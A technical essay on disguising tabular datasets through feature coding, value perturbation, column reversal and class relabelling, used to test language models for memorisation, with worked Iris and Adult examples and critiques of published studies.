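Replacing column names with neutral codes removes their meaning as well as their spelling. Bordt and colleagues use X1 and X2, Silvestri and colleagues use f1 and f2, and *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) uses "Feature 2" or "Column 3". These codes suit a researcher who wants the model to rely only on the pattern in the examples. *From Prompts to Trees* cautions that such masking cannot by itself prove the absence of memorisation, because it also changes the information available to the model.

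A hash is another kind of code, a string such as 9f2c41 that a program computes from the name. It hides as much as X1 does, and because the same name always produces the same string, columns from separate files still match. But anyone who suspects that a column is "age" can hash that word and compare the two strings, unless the evaluator adds a secret value to the name before hashing it. Hashes also lengthen the prompt, because the names appear 84 times with 20 examples, a test row and four features. X1 is simpler when there is only one table.

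Whichever code the evaluator picks, the prompt may still describe the table's shape. Silvestri and colleagues' obfuscated prompt for Iris mentions four numerical features and a target with three classes, and the row below it keeps the file's values of f2 = 3.3, f3 = 1.7 and f4 = 0.5. A statistics teacher would probably recognise the dataset from these details.

### Where the name changes came from

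Researchers first changed feature names to find out whether language models used them. In 2022, Hegselmann and colleagues made three altered versions of their tables. One left out the names and listed only the values. Another attached the names to the wrong columns, so that a person's age might appear as "work hours per week" in every row. The third kept the names but scrambled the values. The researchers consistently replaced each category with another from the same column, and they sorted numbers into ten bins of equal width and then swapped the bins.

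Averaged over nine public tables, the losses shrank as the model got more labelled rows. Wrong names made a difference only up to 16 rows, and with 256 rows every version came close to the best one. Because scrambled values did the most damage, Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on correct values than on names. They may be right, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Unlike wrong names, which leave the data intact, scrambled bins destroy the order of the numbers, so "above 140" is no longer a simple rule for any learner that has to find it from examples.

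In *LIFT* (2022), Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on rows with correct names, shuffled names or placeholders such as x1. Shuffling produced some odd sentences. One prompt about teaching evaluations mentions "a 19 teaching assistant" and an instructor whose ID is "summer". Where they tried two wordings, both results are given here:

| Table | Correct names | No names | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|
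| Vehicle types | 75.3% | 70.2%, 72.0% | 70.2%, 69.2% |
| Teaching evaluations | 69.9%, 69.9% | 65.6%, 66.7% | 60.2%, 64.5% |
| German credit | 72.3%, 74.2% | 71.3%, 67.8% | 73.0%, 71.7% |
| Contraceptive choice | 57.4%, 56.3% | 57.7%, 57.4% | 56.3%, 57.1% |

Dinh and colleagues write that shuffling names lowers performance by a significant margin. The strongest evidence for this is from the vehicle table. On teaching evaluations, scores vary by 5 to 9 points from run to run, which is as large as most of the gaps between versions, and on German credit one of the shuffled versions beat one of the correct ones. Names also made no consistent difference when the model had to predict a number, such as an insurance cost. These models were trained on whole training sets, so the weak effect fits Hegselmann and colleagues' finding that names matter mainly when labelled rows are scarce.

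Shuffled names are useful for this kind of experiment, but they hide the dataset's identity poorly. The prompt still contains all the original names, so a model can recognise the dataset from them, and each name now misdescribes the values it labels.

### Categories

Gorla and Puduppully cite a finding that contamination effects appear in tables with meaningful column names or readable categories. The Adult dataset has many of both. The value "Married-civ-spouse", for example, practically identifies the dataset. As with feature names, replacing it with an ordinary synonym such as "married" hides the unusual spelling but keeps the meaning, while a code such as c2 removes both.

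Replacing values with codes does not hide how often each value occurs. About nine in ten people in Adult come from the United States, so one code fills most of the country column. Another column can also reveal what a code means. Adult records education twice, once in words and once as a number from 1 to 16. In one of Silvestri and colleagues' obfuscated rows, a professional degree has become c14, but the next column still contains 15. The evaluator should delete one of the two columns or recode both.

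The statistical format turns categories into numbers and then standardises them. This is harmless for a yes-or-no feature, but it gives occupations an arbitrary order. Sales might lie halfway between farming and clerical work, and a model or a baseline could treat that order as real. Plain codes such as c0 and c1 avoid this problem. The only categories in Iris are the three species in the target column, and changing class labels raises separate problems.

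### Numbers

Small perturbations are the right choice when the model needs to interpret the values. They prevent an exact match with the file but preserve the units, the range and each row's approximate position. This works well for glucose, because changing 148 to 149 is an error of 0.7%.

For Iris, the two rules of the perturbed format conflict. The measurements have one decimal place, so the smallest possible change is 0.1, which is 2% of 5.1, 3% of 3.5, 7% of 1.4 and 50% of 0.2. Only values of 10 or more could change by as little as 1%, and no Iris measurement is that large. Bordt and colleagues' printed row changes 1.4 by 7% and leaves 0.2 as it is. The result, 5.2, 3.4, 1.3 and 0.2, is also a weak disguise, because another real *setosa* in the file measures 5.2, 3.4, 1.4 and 0.2.

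Counts are also hard to change only slightly. The smallest change to a count of six pregnancies, to five or seven, is about 17%. Changing a Titanic passenger's ticket from first to second class also changes their chance of survival. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that perturbing data requires background knowledge, and they altered only variables that can change slightly without changing their meaning.

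The perturbed format's rules leave zeros unchanged, and zeros are conspicuous in the Pima table. A body mass index of 0 is impossible, so zeros in that column must stand for missing measurements. One patient in Bordt and colleagues' sample prompt has zeros for skin thickness, insulin and body mass index. Replacing these zeros with "not measured" would keep the information and remove a peculiarity of the file.

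Changing the units sometimes works better than adding noise. A glucose reading of 148 milligrams per decilitre becomes 8.2 millimoles per litre, the unit most European laboratories use. The conversion changes nearly every digit in the column but keeps the medical meaning. The Iris measurements could be given in millimetres to two decimal places, which is also precise enough to show noise of 1%.

Standardising removes the units altogether, and suits a test in which the model should have no idea what the numbers measure. The evaluator subtracts the column's mean from each value and divides by the column's standard deviation, z = (x − mean) / sd. With the copy of Iris that comes with the machine-learning library scikit-learn, listed in scikit-learn's *Toy datasets*, the first flower works out as follows:

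| Feature | x | Mean | sd | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 5.1 | 5.843 | 0.828 | −0.90 |
| Sepal width | 3.5 | 3.057 | 0.436 | 1.02 |
| Petal length | 1.4 | 3.758 | 1.765 | −1.34 |
| Petal width | 0.2 | 1.199 | 0.762 | −1.31 |

The second decimal depends on the copy of the dataset and the formula for the standard deviation. The two faulty rows in the UCI file change the sepal width to 1.03. Computing the standard deviation by dividing by 150 instead of 149, as some software does, changes the petal width to −1.32.

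A standardised Iris row may not be well hidden. Many tutorials standardise Iris and print the result, so a model may have seen −0.90, 1.02, −1.34 and −1.31 in that order. Adding noise before standardising and multiplying by an arbitrary constant both help. Bordt and colleagues seem to have done both. Their printed statistical row is roughly −3.3 times the z-scores of their task row. The definition requires only constant variance, which allows the factor of 3.3, but it doesn't include the change of sign.

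The example rows must go through the same changes as the test rows, or accuracy can fall sharply. In *LIFT*, Dinh and colleagues fine-tuned a language model, GPT-J, on images of handwritten digits, each written out as a row of pixel values. It recognised 96.9% of clean test images. When they moved each pixel in the test images up or down by 1% of its range, accuracy fell to 55.8%, while a small conventional network stayed above 99%. Most pixels in a clean image are exactly 0, so the noise probably replaced long runs of zeros with text unlike anything in the training rows. A second version, trained on noisy images, scored 93.5% on the same test.

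### Turning a column upside down

Silvestri and colleagues reverse each numerical column in their swapped version, so that the largest value becomes the smallest. The formula for this is max + min − x. The main text of their paper misprints it as max − x − min, and the appendix has it right. The misprint matters to anyone who copies the formula into a program:

| Feature | Range in Iris | x | max + min − x | max − x − min |
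|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 4.3 to 7.9 | 5.1 | 7.1 | −1.5 |
| Sepal width | 2.0 to 4.4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| Petal length | 1.0 to 6.9 | 1.4 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| Petal width | 0.1 to 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The misprinted formula always gives a value that is too low by twice the column's minimum. It produces an obviously wrong sepal length of −1.5 cm, but its petal values look plausible. The two formulas agree when the column's minimum is 0, so someone who tested the wrong one on a column of counts starting at 0 would not notice the error.

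Silvestri and colleagues also write that no value stays the same. This is true of their categories, but under the correct formula the midpoint of a numerical column maps to itself. The midpoint for sepal length is 6.1, and several flowers in the table have that sepal length.

The reversed row, 7.1, 2.9, 6.5 and 2.4, looks like a large *Iris virginica*. If the feature names are still there, a model that knows the typical measurements of each species may therefore give the wrong answer. This probably helps to explain why the largest model scored below chance on the swapped Iris questions. Reversing the values but keeping the names thus tests whether a model follows the examples when they contradict its prior knowledge. Reversal is better suited to disguising a dataset when the names are neutral, because the model then has no indication of which end of the scale is which. The evaluator also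 has to deal with missing values before reversing a column. In the Pima table, reversal would otherwise turn every missing insulin reading into the highest one in the column.

### Order of rows and columns

Shuffling the rows breaks the sequence a model would need to recite the file. Shuffling is also necessary for a fair prompt, because the first 20 rows of Iris are all *setosa*. Bordt and colleagues drew their 20 examples at random, in proportion to the class frequencies, so their prompts do not follow the file's order.

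Their formats keep the columns in the original order, though, and 5.1, 3.5, 1.4, 0.2 is a familiar sequence. Reordering the columns is an easy extra step, as long as every row in the prompt uses the new order. This may slightly reduce a language model's accuracy. In *LIFT*, GPT-3 scored 98.2% on the handwritten digits with the pixels in their normal order and 96.3% with the pixels scrambled, while gradient-boosted trees scored 97.7% and 97.6%. Accuracy should drop less on an ordinary table than on an image, where neighbouring pixels are related.

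With all the steps done, the first flower can end up in two quite different prompts. This one keeps the meaning, with the measurements in millimetres and about 1% of noise:

```
Predict the kind of flower from its measurements.
IF petal width (mm) = 2.02, sepal length (mm) = 51.43, petal length (mm) = 13.87, sepal width (mm) = 35.28 THEN kind of flower =
```

The other removes the meaning and uses the z-scores from above, without noise so that the numbers are easy to follow:

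```
Predict the target from the inputs.
IF X1 = -1.31, X2 = -0.90, X3 = -1.34, X4 = 1.02 THEN Y =
```

### Which changes affect which learners

Ideally, disguising a dataset does not change the predictions of a classical baseline trained on the altered table. If the predictions do change, the disguise has done more than hide the dataset's identity. Whether they change depends on how the learning algorithm uses numbers.

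| Change | Logistic regression | Decision trees | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling or reversing each column | Same, if unpenalised | Same | Can change |
| Logarithm or another increasing function | Changes | Nearly the same | Changes |
| Binning | Changes | Can change | Changes |
| Rotation | Same | Changes | Same |
| Arbitrary codes, entered as numbers | Changes | Can change | Changes |
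| Arbitrary codes, one yes-or-no column each | Same | Same | Same |

**Rescaling** means multiplying a column by a constant and adding another, as in a change of units, standardising or reversal. Logistic regression multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If petal length goes from centimetres to millimetres, a weight one tenth as large gives the same prediction. But most software, and Bordt and colleagues' baseline, adds a penalty on the squared weights to prevent overfitting. Making the weight one tenth as large reduces its penalty to a hundredth, so the prediction can shift slightly. Decision trees compare one column at a time with a threshold, so the change of units only turns a threshold of 2.45 cm into 24.5 mm. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar example, is more sensitive because a column in millimetres counts ten times as much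 towards the distance as it did in centimetres.

A **logarithm**, like squaring a column of positive values, keeps the order of the values but changes the gaps between them. Decision trees mostly need only the order, but a test value that falls in the gap around a threshold can change sides. In Iris, the longest *setosa* petal is 1.9 cm and the shortest petal of the other species is 3.0 cm, so a tree usually splits halfway, at 2.45 cm. If the evaluator squares the column, the halfway point between 3.61 and 9 is 6.305, which corresponds to 2.51 cm. A new flower with a 2.48 cm petal would then fall on the *setosa* side. Logistic regression is affected more generally, because a rule that is linear in glucose is not linear in its logarithm.

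**Binning** discards information, so it can affect any learner. With ten bins of equal width, as Hegselmann and colleagues used, the first flower becomes 3, 7, 1, 1. *Setosa* petals still fall in different bins from all the others, but some *versicolor* and *virginica* flowers that differed slightly now have identical values. A tree keeps its predictions only if its thresholds happen to match the bin edges.

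A **rotation** mixes columns together. Turning the standardised petal length and width through 45 degrees replaces them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, so −1.34 and −1.31 become −1.87 and 0.02. No column now measures anything in particular, so the data are well disguised. Distances between rows stay the same, so a nearest-neighbour classifier is unaffected. Logistic regression is also unaffected, even with a penalty on the squared weights, because a rotation preserves the sum of those squares too. Decision trees do worse, because a rule such as "glucose above 140" becomes a slanted line, which a tree can only approximate with many small splits. A language model may have the same difficulty. Dinh and colleagues plotted the class boundaries of their fine-tuned models and found them parallel to the axes, like those of trees. It is less clear whether this also holds for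 few-shot prompts.

**Arbitrary codes** are harmless for categories with no natural order, but they can scramble the order of others, such as education levels. Suppose school, bachelor's, master's and doctorate become 3, 1, 4 and 2. Before the change, a decision tree could separate master's and doctorate from the rest with one split. Now it needs three, and logistic regression can't separate them at all if the codes enter as a single number. Giving each category its own yes-or-no column solves the problem for both models. Hegselmann and colleagues found that their baselines did worse with integer codes than with separate columns, even without deliberate scrambling.

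When codes replace category values, a language model reads them as text and has to learn from the examples in the prompt what each code implies. The Adult dataset has 16 education levels, so many of their codes will appear once or not at all in a prompt with 20 examples.

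## Renaming, permuting and flipping the class labels

An evaluator can code every feature of a table and still give the dataset away in the last word of each example. Here is a finished Iris row with coded features and its original label:

```
IF X1 = -1.31, X2 = -0.90, X3 = -1.34, X4 = 1.02 THEN Y = Iris-setosa
```

The species names in Iris identify the dataset, so a model can guess that the inputs are petal and sepal measurements. The income bracket ">50K" likewise identifies Adult. Class names also appear wherever the instructions list the permitted answers. *Decompose, Compare, and Decide* (2026), a study of image classification, replaces them with "Class 1", "Class 2" and so on in both the examples and the list of options, so that the model has to rely on the pictures.

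Renaming the classes makes no difference to a learner that uses only the examples. Logistic regression draws the same boundary whether the classes are "yes" and "no" or "A" and "B". *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports nearly the same for TabICLv2, a model built for tables that uses labelled rows to predict the labels of new ones. Moving every class code up by one changed its accuracy by a median of 0.01 percentage points across 49 datasets, while shuffling the labels among the example rows reduced it to chance. Since renaming leaves the rule as easy to find as before, a language model that loses accuracy was either using information in the old names or handles the new ones badly.

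To measure this loss, the evaluator has to change the labels separately from the features. *From Prompts to Trees* masked both at once, with "Class 0" and "Class 1" as the answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 20.14 points over 24 comparisons. That average doesn't separate the effect of masking the labels from the effect of masking the features.

### Six examples, relabelled three ways

Neutral labels replace the class names with letters or unrelated words. Permuted labels are the familiar names assigned to different classes. Flipped labels swap opposites, so "high" means low and vice versa.

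Suppose a made-up table gives each patient's glucose and risk class, and the prompt contains six examples. The last four lines of the table show how a model would label two new patients if it followed the examples, and if it instead followed its prior, meaning what it learned about glucose and risk in training.

| Glucose | Original | Neutral | Permuted | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | low | K | medium | high |
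| 92 | low | K | medium | high |
| 114 | medium | V | high | medium |
| 121 | medium | V | high | medium |
| 158 | high | R | low | low |
| 176 | high | R | low | low |
| New patient, 170: follows examples | high | R | low | low |
| New patient, 170: follows prior | high | can only guess | high | high |
| New patient, 118: follows examples | medium | V | high | medium |
| New patient, 118: follows prior | medium | can only guess | medium | medium |

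With the original labels, both models get everything right, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. Neutral labels distinguish them because the prior contains no information about what K, V and R stand for. Permuted labels distinguish them on every row. Flipped labels do not distinguish them on the patient with a glucose of 118, because "medium" has no opposite and keeps its meaning. With only two classes, as in Adult or the Pima table, the only way to permute the labels is to flip them.

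A model can still use its prior knowledge when the class labels are neutral. If it knows what glucose readings mean, it needs only one example of each class to work out that the label R means high risk, and can then apply the thresholds it already knows. A researcher who wants the model to learn the whole rule from the examples therefore has to code the features as well. A hospital should instead keep meaningful labels and change only their wording.

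Once the features are coded, permuted labels can instead help test whether a model has recognised the table from its numbers. If names such as X1 hide what the features measure, calling the small flowers *virginica* shouldn't lower accuracy, so a drop would suggest that the model has recognised the data.

### Why 0 and 1 are not neutral

Digit labels still carry meaning because by convention 1 is the positive class, such as diabetes in the Pima file or survival in Titanic. The convention can also mislead a model in scikit-learn's breast cancer table, where 0 is malignant and 1 is benign. Scikit-learn numbers the Iris species in alphabetical order, with 0 for *setosa*, 1 for *versicolor* and 2 for *virginica*. The *setosa* row that Bordt and colleagues print in their statistical format still ends in 0.

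Consecutive integer codes can also reveal a missing class, which affects the previous section's test, where the examples left out one class. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* calls the success of its model, Claude Opus 4.6, direct evidence of memorisation. It may be, but the model answered in integer codes, so it could have inferred the missing one. If the examples contain only the codes 0 and 2, and the new flowers look unlike either group, 1 is an obvious guess. If the classes were labelled K, R and V instead, examples containing only K and R would not suggest V.

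Letters in alphabetical order are only slightly better than digits, because A usually comes first and often means best. Even the programming placeholders "foo" and "bar" nearly always appear in that order.

### Assigning labels at random, more than once

Since no set of labels is perfectly neutral, the evaluator should assign them to the classes at random, repeat the test with several assignments and average the results. With two classes there are only two possible assignments, and with three there are six, so the evaluator can practically run them all. For a table with ten classes, a few random assignments are enough. The example rows and test rows should stay the same across runs so that only the labels differ.

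Testing only one assignment of labels to classes can be badly misleading when the classes differ in size. Suppose a model classifies 60 of 100 people in Adult correctly and answers "A" for the other 40 because it is unsure. Of those 40, 30 have low incomes. The model scores 90% if A stands for low income and 70% if A stands for high income. The average, 80%, is the expected score if the model picked each label with equal probability on the uncertain rows.

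Recent models are still sensitive to the names and order of class labels. In *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026) gave several models rows from ten tables and either renamed the answer options to "A" and "B" or reversed their order. A description of each option stayed in the prompt, so no information was lost. These changes altered 14–30% of the classifications made by two open-weight language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, while resending the identical request altered only 2–9%. Reversing the options changed 23% of the classifications made by GPT-6 Luna Decisions, a version of an OpenAI model that returns a probability for each option. Across all the tasks in the study, at least 92% of its changed answers moved to whichever option was now first. Evaluators should therefore shuffle the order of the options too.

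So some of the accuracy a model loses under neutral labels may be unrelated to meaning. Zhang and colleagues also tested three models trained to choose among fixed options, and these changed only 2–8% of their answers. Two of the three started from Qwen3.8-27B, so further training can apparently remove much of this sensitivity, although one of them also sorts the options before processing them.

Every class should appear among the examples, whatever the labels are. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave six small language models eight examples that all carried the same misleading label. None exceeded 12% accuracy, compared with 51–86% when the labels were shuffled. The largest, Qwen3-8B, scored 0% when all eight examples carried the misleading label and 42% when seven did. A random draw of 20 rows could easily leave out a rare class.

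### Flipped and neutral labels in older models

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely hurt language models' accuracy. This suggests that the models were mostly relying on what they had learned in training.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2023) obtained a different result with larger models. They tested five families of models from OpenAI and Google on seven text tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A prompt usually contained 16 examples per class, and each model answered 100 test questions per task.

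In the flipped condition, a growing share of the example labels on the two-class tasks was reversed, but answers were still scored against the true labels. A model that followed fully flipped examples should therefore score far below the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed them. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The original GPT-3 models and Flan-PaLM, the versions of PaLM with extra training on instructions, did not fall below guessing level.

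In the neutral condition, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with "Foo" and "Bar". Large models lost little accuracy, but small models lost much more. On detecting hate speech and judging whether one sentence follows from another, two smaller models in OpenAI's Codex family scored near chance, while the largest scored over 80%. The largest model did about equally well in most cases when the labels were digits, letters or the names of fruit, in either order. The smallest Codex model also did worse when the prompt said "Review" and "Sentiment" instead of "Input" and "Output", perhaps because those words steered it back towards its prior. This is a good reason to call the target Y instead of Income.

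High accuracy with the labels "Foo" and "Bar" doesn't mean that a model learned the whole task from the examples, because it had already learned from its training data what an enthusiastic review sounds like. When Wei and colleagues replaced every word of the reviews and other texts with a random one, even the largest models fell to chance on almost all tasks. That test is rather harsh, since a person would struggle with it too.

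Their experiment with unnamed numbers is a better comparison for an anonymised table. Each case consisted of 16 random integers between 1 and 1,000, and its class depended on whether a hidden weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. With 16 examples per class, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than 9. None of the language models did better than a support vector machine, a conventional classifier.

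### Can newer small models follow flipped labels?

Studies from 2025 disagree on whether small models can follow flipped labels, partly because they use different standards. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight text tasks, using up to eight examples. On one set of film reviews, an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 90.4% without examples, 92.5% with eight correctly labelled ones and 47.4% with eight whose labels were flipped.

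Krishna Kumar concludes that such models cannot flip their labels, citing a "semantic override rate" of zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model, even one that followed the examples perfectly. The accuracies are more informative. With two classes, an accuracy of 47.4% means that the other 52.6% of answers agreed with the flipped examples. The model may have followed the examples about half the time, or the contradiction may have reduced it to guessing. On film reviews, one flipped example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by over 40, so using more examples, as Wei and colleagues did with 32, might have lowered it further.

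Other results are more favourable to small models. *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model does flip its labels on tasks with a fixed set of answers if it reasons step by step. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) scored models against the flipped labels and found that all improved with examples, including some with under 1.5 billion parameters. Improvement is easy on that scoring, though, because a model that starts by following its prior gets almost everything wrong. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model needed substantially more examples to adopt flipped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona.

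These experiments all use text, and mostly small models, so they are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would handle a table with flipped labels. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues from a theoretical model that larger models take in more features of the prompt, which also makes noise more likely to distract them. On this account, the sensitivity that lets a large model follow flipped labels would also lead it to follow labelling errors, so following flipped labels is not purely a sign of ability.

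### Learning the rule and resisting the habit

A model that calls a glucose of 170 "high" despite flipped examples may have failed to learn the new rule, or may have learned it but reverted to its usual answer. Similarly, a person who agrees to say "green" for red and "red" for green will make mistakes even though they understand the rule.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, faced this problem when they changed the usual conditions of 11 tasks. For example, they asked GPT-4 and other models to add in base 9, or to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models mostly beat chance but did consistently worse than under the usual conditions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures that work only in the familiar version, but note that this inference requires the two versions to be about equally hard.

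They also checked whether the models had understood the changed conditions by asking a much easier question. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. An evaluator could do something similar with flipped labels by repeating one of the example rows as the question. A model that can't reproduce the label given in that row has a more basic problem than failing to learn the rule.

Running the same rows with neutral labels helps more. Wei and colleagues scored answers against the labels in the examples and found that models almost always did better with "Foo" and "Bar" than with flipped labels. The gap was 74 points for one mid-sized model on film reviews. That model must have scored at least 74% with neutral labels, so it could learn to separate the two classes, and most of its failure with flipped labels came from their conflict with its prior. Instruction training raised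 the smallest PaLM model's accuracy with neutral labels by 9.6 points but made the PaLM models worse at following flipped ones. Neutral labels therefore test learning better, since flipped labels mainly measure how strongly a model relies on its prior.

The instructions can make the conflict worse. Wu and colleagues told the models about the changed conditions. Krishna Kumar instead asked the models to classify each review's sentiment as positive or negative, then gave examples with the opposite labels. A model that gave the true sentiment was following the instruction. A fairer prompt would say that the labels may not have their usual meaning and that the model should follow the examples.

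### Flipped labels and biased predictions

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, flipped the example labels in three tables to study social bias in GPT-3.5. For one of these tables, Adult, they put 50 randomly chosen examples in each prompt and compared how often the model correctly classified women and men who earned more than $50,000.

| Prompt | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | High earners recognised, women | High earners recognised, men |
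|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 90% | 74% | 36% | 84% |
| 50 correct examples | 90% | 78% | 43% | 70% |
| 50 flipped examples | 68% | 61% | 80% | 76% |

Without examples, the model correctly classified high-earning men far more often than high-earning women, a gap of 48 points. Correctly labelled examples reduced the gap to 27 points, and examples with flipped labels nearly closed it. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that the bias was in the model before it received the examples. The gap without examples is stronger evidence, because flipping the labels also reverses any link between sex and income in the examples.

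The smaller gap is not much of an improvement in fairness. GPT-3.5 correctly classified more high-earning women because it put more women in the higher bracket, whether or not they belonged there. Its accuracy on women was 68%, and it correctly classified 80% of the high earners among them, so it must have wrongly put at least 32% of the other women in the higher bracket.

GPT-3.5 also only partly followed the flipped examples. If it had reversed every answer it gave with correct examples, its accuracy would have been about 10% for women and 22% for men. It came closer to a full reversal on COMPAS, a table used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Accuracy there fell from 63% to 48% for African American defendants and from 64% to 41% for the others, and the corresponding gap between the groups shrank from 21 points to 8.

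Liu and colleagues write that flipping the labels reduced bias on all three datasets, but their results for German Credit, a table of loan applicants, contradict this. The gap between the shares of women and men whom the model correctly classified as good risks was 0.3 points with correct examples and 17 points with flipped ones, this time in favour of women.

The prompts kept the original feature names and nearly all the original wording of the Adult values, so GPT-3.5's resistance to the flipped labels on Adult could come from stereotypes about women's pay, ordinary knowledge about jobs and education, or having seen the table.

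## Checking that the problem is intact and the dataset is hidden

Heavier changes to a table hide the dataset better but are more likely to damage the prediction problem. Before testing a model on the altered table, an evaluator has to check that the problem is intact and that the dataset is no longer recognisable.

### Is it still the same problem?

The usual check is to train classical baselines on every version of the table and compare their accuracy. Bordt and colleagues did this for their four formats. Each cell gives the accuracy of logistic regression, then that of gradient-boosted trees:

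| Table | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| Adult | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| Diabetes | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.76 |
| Wine | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Iris | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.95 |

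Logistic regression stays within one percentage point of its original score, and the trees lose at most two points, which on Iris is about three flowers. On Adult, the trees' score falls gradually from 0.88 to 0.86, so the changes may have removed a little information, but the problem is essentially intact.

If the baselines lose ten points on the altered table, a similar loss by a language model isn't evidence of memorisation, because that table is harder. Sometimes only one baseline does worse, as when rotating the features lowers the accuracy of tree-based models but not of logistic regression. The information is still in the table, but some models can't easily use it in that form, and the language model may be one of them.

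Baseline scores cannot reveal a change that doesn't affect them. Trees score the same on standardised columns as on the originals, even if the new values are unfamiliar to a language model. The misprinted formula for reversing a column, which gives a sepal length of −1.5 cm, would also go unnoticed, because it only shifts the column relative to the correct formula and a baseline trained on the shifted values does just as well. The check is much better at catching mistakes such as shuffling the rows without their labels, which would reduce every baseline's score to chance level.

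The baseline should also receive the same table as the language model. Logistic regression still scored 0.86 on Adult in the statistical format despite the arbitrary number codes, so Bordt and colleagues probably gave it a separate column for each category. If so, only the language model had to work with the codes. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model* (2026) avoids this mismatch by training its logistic model on the same binned values that the language model receives.

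The baselines' scores, such as 0.86 on Adult, suggest that they learned from far more than the 20 rows in the language model's prompt. Replacing Adult's 16 education levels with codes, for instance, can leave a pattern easy to find in thousands of rows but make it hard to find in 20. An evaluator can check for this by also training the baseline on just 20 rows and repeating this over many random draws.

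### Can the model still identify the dataset?

Four tests help to answer this:

| Test | Result if the dataset is hidden | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to name the source | Wrong guesses | The model recognises the table |
| Repeat the completion tests on the altered file | No correct rows | The model can still recite the file |
| Give no examples | Accuracy at chance | The features or instructions still contain a clue |
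| Shuffle the labels of the examples | Accuracy at chance | The answers come from something other than the examples |

The evaluator should run the naming and completion tests on the original table first. If a model can't name the original Iris, its failure to name the disguised version isn't evidence that the disguise works. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of credit-default tables, applies the same principle by pairing each of its automatic leak checks with a test that recreates the leak and confirms that the check catches it.

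### Asking for the name

A test of whether a model can identify the dataset should require a best guess, since the model may otherwise respond that it doesn't recognise a dataset it can identify. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) masks texts about companies, then asks a model to name the company, its industry and the date, guessing if necessary. If the model gets the company or the date right, the text needs more masking. The same cycle of masking and testing works for tables.

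A test of whether a model can name a dataset must not include the name in the prompt. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* reports that a 32-billion-parameter model identified Adult by name even though it couldn't reproduce the column names. But the test appears to be the one from tabmemcheck, which puts the dataset's name in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it.

A model can also guess the dataset's name correctly without recognising the data. Many models would probably answer "Pima" for any table of glucose and body mass index readings, because Pima is the most famous one. The evaluator can measure how often a model does this by asking the same question about a made-up table with the same columns.

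Such a control matters because models sometimes name a dataset's source even after it has been disguised. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked models to write prediction code for two disguised public datasets, one on healthcare costs and one on a job-training programme. For the healthcare data, they renamed the columns, invented an Australian health network as the source, dropped 15% of the rows and two columns, and added noise of about 5% to the costs. Five recent models still mentioned the source dataset, its paper or its authors in 276 of 1,050 healthcare responses (26.3%), compared with 17 of 1,050 for the job-training data (1.6%).

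Zhang and Coston caution that some of these mentions refer to related studies and that a model might recognise a source without mentioning it. The healthcare paper is well known for showing what goes wrong when an algorithm uses cost as a stand-in for medical need, so a model might cite it in any task about predicting healthcare costs. The 26.3% figure therefore probably overestimates how often the models recognised the table.

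An older experiment is hard to interpret because it lacks a naming test. In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) had AI agents build predictive models for 75 past Kaggle competitions. To look for contamination, they rewrote all 75 descriptions by hand, removing competition names, references to Kaggle and any text that wasn't strictly required. An agent using GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

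Chan and colleagues conclude that contamination had little effect on their results, though they don't rule out subtler effects. Their experiment supports this only weakly. They rewrote the descriptions but not the data, and they don't report checking whether GPT-4o could still name the competitions. If it could, the scores would have stayed the same whether or not recognition helped. The standard errors, 0.6 and 1.0 points, are also consistent with a real loss of about two points, roughly a quarter of the medals.

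### Completing rows, and predicting without useful examples

When repeating the completion tests, the evaluator should compare the answers with both the original and the perturbed file. The perturbed Iris table starts with 5.2, 3.4, 1.3, 0.2, and its next row is 5.0, 2.9, 1.3, 0.2. A model that continues with 4.9, 3.0, 1.4, 0.2 has given the second row of the original file, so it has almost certainly recognised the dataset. A program that checks only the perturbed file would count this as a failure to recognise it.

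The two remaining tests measure accuracy, and they work poorly with neutral class labels. If the prompt has no examples and the labels are K and R, nothing shows which letter stands for diabetes, so even a model that has memorised every row can score badly. For these runs only, the evaluator should restore the file's own codes, 0 and 1, and leave the features disguised.

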